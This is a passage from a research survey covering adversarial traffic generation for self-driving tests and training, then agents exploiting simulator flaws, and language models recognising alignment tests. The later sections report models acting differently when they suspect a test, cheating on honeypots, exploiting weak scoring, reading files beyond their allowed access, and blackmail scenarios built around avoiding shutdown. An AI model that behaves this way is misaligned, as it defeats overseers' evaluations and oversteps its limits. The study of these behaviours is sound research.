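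Errors in step 1 do less harm. The tested car's reactions are unknown in advance, so the program estimates the danger of each manoeuvre using a stand-in model of a driver. If the stand-in lacks a weakness that the tested car has, the program will seldom stage the manoeuvre that exposes it. The natural part of the mixture still gives that manoeuvre some chance of occurring, so the crash-rate estimate stays correct on average, but it may take far more tests to become accurate.

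Feng and colleagues measured the benefit by counting how many 400-metre drives they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. For one simulated car, they needed 43.9 million drives in natural traffic and 87,400 in adversarial traffic, about 500 times fewer. For a second, safer car, they needed 141 million and 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. They also checked five types of collision separately for the safer car, and the weighted rates matched those in natural traffic.

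Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the calculated dangers with a neural network that learned when and how the other cars should interfere. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a similar task because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives the network no information about crashes. The network learned after the researchers deleted the safe moments, more than 99% of all steps, from the training data.

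In natural traffic, the simulated car crashed in about 37 of the 234 million drives the team ran, or 0.158 per million. In adversarial traffic, it crashed in about 10,000 of 3.15 million drives, or 3,210 per million. To recover the natural rate, the team had to count each adversarial crash, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. On simulated highways, the method needed between 940 and 2,300 times fewer tests than testing in natural traffic.

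The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator linked to the car. The crash-rate estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. Natural traffic would have required an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. The paper's largest speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from this comparison. Nobody could run that many tests with a real car to check the estimate, so the evidence that the weighted rate is correct comes from the simulations.

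These tests mainly examine how a car behaves around other vehicles on roads of different shapes. Feng and colleagues say covering weather and other conditions would need more data. Virtual traffic is also a weak test of whether a car's sensors recognise what is in front of it.

The crash rate includes collisions that no driver could have prevented. In one case from the 2023 study, three cars boxed in the tested car by cutting in, changing lanes and accelerating from behind. Including such crashes is not a problem when estimating the total rate, because the weights give rare combinations of maneuvers very little influence on it. But an engineer who wants to improve the car needs to know which crashes it could have avoided.

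### Keeping generated traffic realistic

Several generators published in 2026 are meant to produce individual dangerous scenarios that engineers can study or train on. They don't weight crashes by how often they would naturally occur, so their collision rates measure how effectively they make a driving system crash and can't be used to estimate how often it would crash on the road. Any claim that the scenarios are realistic has to be based on how the other vehicles move.

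In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into plausible traffic by removing the noise in small steps. It had learned from a 1,500-hour dataset of human driving. At each step, the program nudged one car's path towards a cut-in or sudden braking, while the network pulled it back towards ordinary driving.

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user describe the scenario in words. A language model finds similar situations in recordings of intersections and writes a structured description, which software converts into a program for a simple driving simulator. A separately trained agent then drives the hostile car.

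In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a collection of collision knowledge, based partly on NHTSA's 2007 crash typology, and trained a small language model on it. For each recorded traffic scene, the model selects a suitable type of collision, the car that should cause it, and up to two others that should block the escape routes. Another program chooses the paths and rejects those that break traffic rules. When several cars hit the tested car, it is hard to tell what went wrong. This happened in 44% of scenarios without this guidance and in none with it.

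| Generator | What counted as realistic | Crashes of the tested car | Evidence that crashes were avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | The hostile car's speed, acceleration and jerkiness stay close to ordinary driving | At-fault collisions rose from 4% to 23% for one driving system and 26% for another | One system sometimes braked in time where the other crashed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Smooth paths, and a natural spread of times to collision and of gaps between crossing cars | 71%, against 63% with an earlier generator | After practice, a car avoided more of them |
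| Wang and colleagues | Speeds, accelerations and turns distributed as in natural driving | 93% when the car replayed a recorded path, 39–47% when it could react | About half disappeared once the car could react |

All three measures compare generated movements with ordinary driving, and each has a weakness. Zhang and colleagues used time to collision to show both that their traffic was realistic and that it was dangerous. The shorter times that make traffic more dangerous also make it less typical of ordinary driving, so this measure cannot support both claims without a separate standard for how people drive just before real crashes.

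Wang and colleagues' generator matched natural speeds much more closely than earlier generators did, but not natural accelerations. Even after all the filters, 13% of its scenarios broke the limit on acceleration and 19% broke the limit on sideways acceleration. A crash caused by a car's physically impossible motion is an artifact, and changing the tested system to handle it may be wasted effort.

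The evidence on whether the crashes were avoidable is mostly indirect. Pal and colleagues noticed that a hostile car aimed straight at the tested car tends to cause abrupt collisions that leave no time to react, so they aimed it at where the tested car would be a moment later. But they used this correction in their intersection scenarios, while the collision rates in the table come from cut-ins combined with braking. They also hand-picked only 25 scenes. Neither driving system ever steered to avoid the danger, so even some of the crashes that both had may have been avoidable.

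In Wang and colleagues' method, the program revises a scenario up to five times if the tested car survives it. If the car escaped by braking early, for example, the program delays the danger and shortens the remaining braking distance. This raised the collision rate against reacting cars to 52–55%. It also makes unavoidable crashes more likely, since the program keeps removing whatever saved the car. None of the three studies reports how an attentive human driver, like the one in Regulation 157, would have fared in the same scenarios.

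Some developers have built *world models*, which generate what the car's sensors would record as well as how the traffic moves. The British company Wayve described one called GAIA-2 in 2025, and Waymo announced another in February 2026, with examples that included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Developers could use such models to test whether a car recognises something it has never seen, which virtual traffic cannot test well. Wayve compared statistical features of generated and real video, while Waymo's announcement relied mainly on examples. Neither kind of evidence establishes how a real car would have responded or whether a generated collision was avoidable, because video can look right and still show a car stopping faster than its brakes allow.

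### Failures on the road

When an automated car fails on the road, the situation may have been missing from its tests, the tests may have included an unrealistic version of it, or the developers may have known about it and the car mishandled it anyway. Companies publish few details of their simulated tests, so outsiders can usually only partly determine which of these happened.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

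Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its software was designed to move out of traffic after one. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of its cameras. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The dragging was therefore avoidable, regardless of whether the first collision was.

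Cruise had anticipated that its cars might have to act after a collision and had written a response, but that response was wrong for a person trapped underneath. It is unclear whether Cruise had ever simulated a trapped pedestrian and, if so, whether the sensor data made the pedestrian too easy to detect. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles, so even at the higher rate they had only about a 40% chance of encountering one in ordinary driving.

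A search for collisions could also easily have missed the worst part of the San Francisco accident, which came after the first impact. The simulations of Feng and colleagues stop when a crash happens, and adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues used it, ends once it finds a near-collision. To find the worst part, an engineer would have had to let the simulation continue and count later injury as a separate failure.

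Every American driver is supposed to know to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around such a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software.

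This was a known situation that the cars mishandled. The violations after the update suggest that the first correction covered too few of the ways a car can meet a stopped bus, such as from a side road or with the stop arm partly hidden. The public accounts do not show whether Waymo simulated too few buses, simulated them too simply, or simulated them realistically but the cars still handled them badly. A search that rewards only crashes would have helped little, because a car can pass a school bus illegally many times without hitting anyone. The designer has to define the illegal pass as a failure before any algorithm can search for it.

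Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars asked at once that the requests formed a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company said that it had introduced the checks early in its deployment and would adapt them to its present scale.

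The cars had evidently encountered single dark traffic lights before. The failure came from hundreds of cars sharing the same staff, and Waymo has not said whether it had rehearsed a citywide blackout. The crash searches simulate a single automated car among human drivers, so they would never have produced that backlog, no matter how well the traffic was chosen.

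## Training driving agents on adversarial traffic

Programs that find crashes for testing driving agents can also be used to train them. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this through *closed-loop adversarial training*. It changes one vehicle's path in a recorded traffic scene to endanger the car being trained, trains the car's policy on the altered scene, and then looks for a new threat to the improved policy. CAT has since become the usual baseline for newer designs.

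### How the loop works

The raw material was 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds. The first second plays as recorded, and the program may replace one other vehicle's path during the remaining eight. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a recorded scene at random.
2. Use a network trained on ordinary traffic to predict 32 paths the other vehicle might take, each with a probability.
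3. Compare every path with the trained car's last five drives through the same scene, and check which pairs would collide.
4. Multiply each path's probability by its estimated chance of causing a collision, and select the path with the highest product.
5. Run the scene with that path and update the policy.
6. Save the new drive, so that the next threat in this scene suits the way the car drives now.

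Suppose one path has a probability of 20% and would hit the car in one of its last five drives, while another has a probability of 5% and would hit it in all five. If the drives count equally, multiplying each path's probability by its share of collisions gives 0.04 and 0.05, so the program selects the second path. Once the policy learns to brake earlier, that path might hit the car in only two of the last five drives. Its product would then be 0.02, and the program would switch to the first path.

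Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100. A policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 19.9% of the unaltered test scenes and 43.3% of those with a threat. Generating all the threats once, before training, reduced these rates to 17.2% and 37.0%. Closed-loop training, which updated the threats as the policy changed, reduced them to 13.4% and 28.2%. More than half of the improvement from closed-loop training therefore came from updating the threats.

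Even the best of these agents still drove badly, crashing in more than one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes. The simulator may have caused some of these crashes, because the other cars repeat their recorded paths and cannot brake for a trained car that behaves differently from the original driver. The results are useful for comparing training methods, but they are weak evidence of how safe a real car would be.

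### Four ways to choose better practice

CAT searches for plausible collisions, but it doesn't check whether a threat resembles a real crash, suits the policy's current ability or leaves the car a way to escape. Later designs address these gaps.

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real crashes to guide the choice of adversarial paths. They selected 144 avoidable crashes from about 1,000 surveillance videos and extracted the paths of 385 road users. They trained a network to group similar behaviour, first on everyday driving labelled safe, neutral or unsafe, and then on the crashes. For each scene, the program narrows 32 candidate paths to the six that come closest to the trained car and selects the one most like known unsafe driving. The researchers added this step to CAT and to SEAL, a generator whose hostile car can react during the scene.

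Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, made the severity of the generated threats adjustable. Their generator, SAGE, combines two versions of CAT's prediction network, one tuned mainly for danger and the other mainly for realism. Both learn to rank any path that obeys the road layout above any path that doesn't. Averaging the two networks' weights in different proportions produces milder or harsher threats without more tuning. The driving agent's training starts with mild, infrequent threats, which then become harsher and more frequent.

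In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (June 2026) tried to remove threats that the car could not survive. They had a rule-based expert drive through the threats, and tuned the generator towards those in which the expert avoided a crash and covered at least 85% of the route. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each stored scenario, and training favours those where it is likely to fail. They describe their method, AlignADV, as learnability-guided, but unlike the p × (1 − p) measure, it gives the highest priority to scenarios that the policy never solves, so it relies on the generator to exclude impossible ones.

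*Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolved the whole mix of scenes used for training. The pool contained 400 recorded scenes, 1,510 variations on them and 658 threats generated by CAT. In each round, ten copies of a policy each trained on a different mix for 25,000 steps and then took the same driving test. The next round's copies inherited the best performers' skills and altered versions of their mixes. After 12 rounds, the researchers condensed the most successful mixes into a fixed six-stage schedule. Fast, dense traffic dominates the third stage, but the last two stages return to calm traffic with wide gaps, so the danger does not increase steadily.

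The table compares each design with training on recorded traffic and with CAT. Route completion is the share of the planned route the car covers, and a drive is successful if the car reaches the destination.

| Design and measure | Recorded traffic only | CAT | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCG: crashes, average of seven tests | 39% | 29% | 29% added to CAT, 31% added to SEAL |
| RCG: successful drives in recorded traffic | 50% | 51% | 52% added to CAT, 56% added to SEAL |
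| SAGE: crashes in recorded traffic | 23% | 18% | 16% |
| SAGE: crashes under its own threats | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| SAGE: route completion in recorded traffic | 72% | 67% | 77% |
| AlignADV: crashes in recorded traffic | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| AlignADV: crashes under threats | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| AlignADV: route completion in recorded traffic | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Evolved schedule: crashes in recorded traffic | 18% | 16% | 13% |
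| Evolved schedule: successful drives in recorded traffic | 80% | 82% | 85% |

The real crashes in RCG seem to have helped. With SEAL, average success over the seven tests was 38% when the network had learned only from everyday driving and 43% when it had also learned from the crash videos. When neither the safety labels nor the videos guided the choice of threat, success was 34%, slightly lower than with training on recorded traffic alone.

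The evolved schedule did less well on a second dataset, nuScenes. Policies trained with it had a crash rate of 22%, the same as those trained on recorded traffic, although they left the road less often. The best policy from the evolutionary search crashed in only 13% of the nuScenes scenes, but the search used ten times as much training as one run of the schedule.

Many of these differences are only a few percentage points, and results often varied by that much between repeated runs. The five studies are also not fully independent, because they all used the same simulator and recordings from the same dataset, and the last three share an author, Jian Sun.

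### Do unavoidable crashes spoil the training?

The main objection to adversarial training is that the adversary may create situations that no policy could survive. The policy may then learn only to drive too cautiously everywhere, or learn nothing, like the hopping robot whose reward fell to zero under an unrestricted adversary.

With CAT, by contrast, trained policies crashed less on average in all five studies than those trained on recorded traffic alone. This may be partly because CAT's threats come from a network that predicts ordinary driving, which limits how extreme they can be. The expert used by Mei and colleagues coped with 96% of the roughly 15,000 candidate paths before any tuning, and 99.9% after it. But CAT selects the most threatening candidate in each scene, so unavoidable threats may have been much more common in training than among the candidates.

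Mei and colleagues also trained a policy without the hopeless threats, still choosing scenes at random. The crash rate fell from 16.0% to 14.8% in recorded traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% under threats. Route completion rose by about two percentage points in both. This suggests that hopeless threats do some harm, but the improvement in recorded traffic was small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing scenarios according to the policy's predicted weaknesses then reduced the crash rate in recorded traffic by another three points, so the order of practice seems to have mattered at least as much as removing the hopeless threats.

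The experiment relies on the expert to determine which threats are survivable, and the expert can be wrong in both directions. It has access to the exact future path of every other car, so it may survive a threat that no ordinary driver could have foreseen. It responds to danger only by braking or accelerating along its lane, so it may fail where swerving would have worked. The attentive driver in Regulation 157, who needs time to react, would be a more realistic standard for the first problem, but that driver only brakes, so the second problem would remain.

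### Timid drivers and drivers who leave the road

Average speed is the most direct evidence of timidity, and only Nie and colleagues reported it. In recorded traffic, their CAT-trained policy drove 20% slower than the one trained without threats and completed less of the route. A policy trained on threats from a simple hand-written rule drove 34% slower and completed 63% of the route. Some adversarial training therefore does make driving agents more timid.

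SAGE's policy, however, drove 3% faster than the one trained on recorded traffic, completed more of the route and crashed less, so adversarial training does not have to make a driving agent timid. But SAGE changed both the realism of the threats and the schedule on which they became harsher, so we cannot tell which change helped. It also did not specifically remove unavoidable crashes. Mei and colleagues did, but without speeds from their experiment, we cannot tell whether threats the agent could not escape had slowed the CAT-trained policy.

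Route completion can hide timidity because a crash ends the drive, so a policy that crashes less can complete more of its routes even if it drives more slowly. In the original CAT experiment, crashes in recorded traffic fell by about a third but route completion stayed at about 73%, possibly because the policy drove more slowly. In the AlignADV experiment, CAT training slightly increased route completion, so timidity may depend on training details that differ between the studies.

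Stoler and colleagues found another side effect. Averaged over their seven tests, CAT training reduced crashes from 39% to 29% but increased road departures from 25% to 35%. The policy had apparently learned to avoid other cars without learning to stay on the road. The success rate rose only from 36% to 37%, so measuring collisions alone would have made CAT look much more successful than it was. Adding RCG to CAT reduced road departures to 31%, and the version with SEAL reduced them to 27%.

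### Threats from an unfamiliar generator

A policy trained and tested on the same generator may learn patterns specific to that generator, much as pilots learned which events a particular examiner liked to stage. Zhang and colleagues tested CAT only on recorded traffic and on threats that CAT itself generated. Nie and colleagues ran a better check by testing each policy on threats from three generators. The table shows the crash rates.

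| Policy trained on | SAGE threats | CAT threats | Hand-written rule's threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| Hand-written rule | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |

The policy trained with a given generator crashed less on that generator's threats than the other policies did. Compared with training on recorded traffic, training with CAT reduced crashes by 34% on CAT's own threats but by only 16% on each of the other two kinds, so CAT lost about half its benefit when the generator changed. SAGE kept nearly all of its benefit. Its result on the hand-written rule's threats is more convincing than its result on CAT's, because SAGE and CAT use the same underlying prediction network.

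Stoler and colleagues tested their policies on threats from five generators, including GOOSE, which trains the hostile car by reinforcement learning. Neither the CAT nor the SEAL policies had trained on GOOSE's threats. The policy trained on recorded traffic succeeded in 41% of them, the CAT-trained policy in 37%, and the policy trained with SEAL and RCG in 46%. With four runs per method, CAT's lower score may be due to chance, but there is no sign that its benefit carried over to GOOSE's threats.

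These policies drove poorly in the same experiment. Stoler and colleagues included a car that repeated the human driver's recorded path, whatever the other vehicles did. It succeeded in 59% of GOOSE's scenes and beat every trained policy on three of the five kinds of threat. A method that improves policies this weak may not improve one that already drives well.

Mei and colleagues do not identify the generator they used to test AlignADV on adversarial traffic, so its advantage might hold only for threats like those used in training. Ye and colleagues tested the evolved schedule only on recorded traffic, so their results support using it to teach ordinary driving but do not show whether it helps in an emergency.

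### Hand-written scenarios, random changes and self-play

None of the five studies trained a policy on a set of expert-written emergencies, such as the cut-ins and sudden stops in the guidance to Regulation 157. The closest comparison is the hand-written rule, which bends another vehicle's path towards the trained car. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with this rule had the lowest crash rate in recorded traffic, 13%, but was also the slowest. An expert could presumably write more varied emergencies, so this result is weak evidence against scripted practice. Ye and colleagues also tried a conventional curriculum, moving from easy scenes to hard ones, which produced an 81% success rate on the Waymo recordings, about the same as CAT.

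Some of the benefit of training against an adversary might come from seeing more varied driving, so random changes to traffic would be an important control. A direct test would replace CAT's choice of the most dangerous path with a random choice from the same 32 paths, but none of the studies reports one. Ye and colleagues ran their search once with randomly chosen training mixes. The resulting policy succeeded in 70% of the Waymo test scenes, compared with 82% for the best evolved policy and an average of 80% for training on recorded traffic. This is only one run, but it suggests that variety alone is not enough.

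In *self-play*, many copies of a policy drive on the same simulated roads and learn from encountering one another. Threats arise when inexperienced drivers make mistakes or compete for the same gap, so nobody has to design them. The difficulty also changes as the drivers improve. However, every driver is trained to avoid crashes, so some dangerous human behaviour, such as drifting across a lane while looking at a phone, may rarely appear.

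Self-play can also provide far more practice. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without recordings of human driving, and it outperformed earlier systems on several driving benchmarks. SAGE and AlignADV each used a million training steps, or about 28 hours of driving at ten steps per second. Choosing threats carefully may matter most when practice is this limited. A policy with thousands of times more experience might encounter enough dangerous situations without an adversary, or it might still miss rare events that an adversary would find.

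None of the five studies includes self-play as a baseline, and none compares the four newer designs with one another. To choose between these approaches, researchers would need to train the same policy with each one for an equal amount of practice, then test it on avoidable threats from a source that none of the approaches used in training. They would also need to report speed and road departures, because a policy can have a low crash rate and still do badly on either measure.

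## Cases in which learning agents exploited the scenario

Driving policies trained with CAT lost about half of the benefit of that training when the threats came from an unfamiliar generator, so they had probably learned some patterns specific to their training traffic. This is a mild form of artifact exploitation, and it is hard to identify precisely. In other cases, researchers saw an agent succeed through a trick that would be useless outside the simulator, and could name the flaw that made it possible.

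*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. Collections like this are good evidence that a kind of exploit can happen but poor evidence of how often it does, because few people write up the runs in which an agent did what they expected.

### Errors in simulated physics and software

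In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with rooms, boxes and ramps. The agents could move objects and lock them in place. Hiders gained a point for each step when all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and seekers scored the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

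The first version of the hide-and-seek space had no outer boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders picked up a piece of wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and kept running. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the space and taking 10 points from any agent that went too far outside it.

A later exploit lasted longer. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After about 380 million games, seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. Baker and colleagues' measure of box movement rose only slightly when this "surfing" began, so anyone relying on that measure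 could have missed it. The hiders eventually defended themselves by locking every box before building anything.

Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle so that it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI's short account of the project, *Emergent tool use*, notes that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways.

The flaw can also be in the software around the simulated world. In early experiments with the video game StarCraft II, researchers trained teams of agents to win small battles. Scores rose, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Anthropic's *System Card*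 (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar recent case, in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

An unexpected solution is not always an artifact, though. Benchmarks for simulated walking robots usually end an attempt when the robot's body drops too low. When one team removed that rule, a humanoid robot immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this among exploits of a weak environment, but nothing in their account indicates that the physics was wrong, and a real robot might be able to move the same way. Finding out would require a trial on a real robot or in a more accurate simulator.

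### Errors in a learned world model

A world model is a neural network, so its mistakes are harder to find than a wrong line in a physics program. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The model learned from recordings of random play. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

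In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game has no such weakness. The policy had an unusual advantage because it received the world model's internal memory as input, much like letting a player see the game's variables.

The researchers remedied this by making the world model less predictable, using a setting called *temperature* that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. The table shows the average number of steps the policy survived, out of a maximum of 2,100, after practising at different temperatures. The researchers counted the game as solved at 750 steps.

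| Temperature during practice | Survival in the world model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures had near-perfect practice scores but did no better in the real game than a policy that moved at random, which survived 210 steps. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. That policy had practised without being shot at, so its high score was not all due to cleverness. When the temperature was set too high, the game became too random to learn.

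The scores inside the model were highest at the setting where the real scores were lowest, so a designer who relied on them would have chosen the worst setting. Choosing a good setting required trials in the real game. Such trials are much harder to run on an aircraft with a failing engine than in Doom.

*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an error in the model usually disappears once the agent tries to exploit it in the real environment and the model learns from the result. The drawback for rare emergencies is that the real machine must go through the failure before the model is corrected.

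Better models will not remove the problem altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that when an agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable for any model whose ranking differs at all from the true one. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. However, the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and training may never find them. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent plans. Within that limit, reversals can still occur, but only small ones.

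### The habits of a fixed opponent

Learning agents can exploit the habits of other agents in a scenario, just as they can exploit errors in its physics. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, used contests between simulated humanoid robots, such as one in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze policies that had already learned the games through self-play, then trained new opponents to beat them.

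The new opponents won reliably without learning to play. A blocker might collapse into an odd posture on the ground, and the runner would lose its balance without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so it had been losing because of what it saw. Further training against one opponent made the runner resistant to that opponent, but the researchers could then train another that beat it.

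Much stronger agents have the same weakness. In 2023, several of the same researchers published an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Human players can learn and use the winning strategy. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including extra training on hand-built positions that contained the trap, but new adversaries got past all three.

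These results qualify the case for training driving agents through self-play. After millions of games against copies of itself, each victim still had weaknesses that those copies had never exploited. The results also mean that a high win rate against one frozen opponent is almost no evidence of general skill, because the winner may have learned only to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

### Signs that a situation is staged

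To test whether a language model will misbehave, developers write a *honeypot*, a made-up situation that tempts it to do so. In one well-known example, the model acts as a company's email assistant and finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. If an artifact in the scenario reveals the staging and the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

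Models have recognised such tests since at least early 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its alignment and often worked out their purpose. When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 later that year on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often stated that it was being tested. The company decided not to publish the full results, according to a system card passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). The tests were all variations on three stories, and Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised many of them without saying so.

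Since then, researchers have looked inside networks for signs that they recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the classifiers may have been detecting differences in topic or style, which a network can register without representing the idea of a test.

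Anthropic measures how often a model's recognition of a test affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviews transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026.

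*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports an earlier figure that should not be added to that series. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, but a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. Counting what models write is no more reliable. Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

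### Does recognition change behaviour?

As cheema points out, we cannot tell from the 43% whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse when it suspected a test, or by how much. Other evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. A study by Nayan and colleagues found that a model can recognise a test without having the separate ability to act on that recognition.

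One recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, appears to cheat less when told that a task is part of a benchmark. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a honeypot task that they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2, released about two months later, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it.

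The experiment used only one task, and telling a model that it is in a test is not the same as letting it find out. But peralice also found other evidence consistent with the result. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts on a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, however, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw, and peralice judged that it takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The improvement may therefore be largely confined to situations that look like traps, and a developer who saw only the honeypot scores would have drawn a much more favourable conclusion. This result is tentative and comes from a few days' work.

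Some tests have already become unusable because models recognized them as tests. Besides the withheld results for Haiku 4.5, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being assessed.

### Training on imitations of the test

One way to correct a model that fails a honeypot is to train it on similar ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios modelled on three hand-written tests, which offered chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Each scenario gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the model did not take the unethical option.

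In another, quite different training set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but the model itself is never tempted. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three original tests. Training sets are measured in *tokens* (words or parts of words).

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
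| Resisting and reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only a third, even though the practice scenarios closely resembled the tests and every example showed the right behaviour. Adding the reasons for the choice reduced it much more. In the advice set, the quality of the answers mattered most. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

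The ranking changed on unseen situations. Anthropic also runs an automated audit, in which a program tests the model in a wide range of simulated conversations. Training on imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the held-out parts of the audit. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of the audit, even though its training set had only a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger imitation set. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on imitations is risky because it lowers the misbehaviour score on the test without much improving the model, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

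Results from a released model support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the imitations, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the imitations. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. A model might also recognise the audit as a test, so even the advice result may overstate how well the model would behave in real use.

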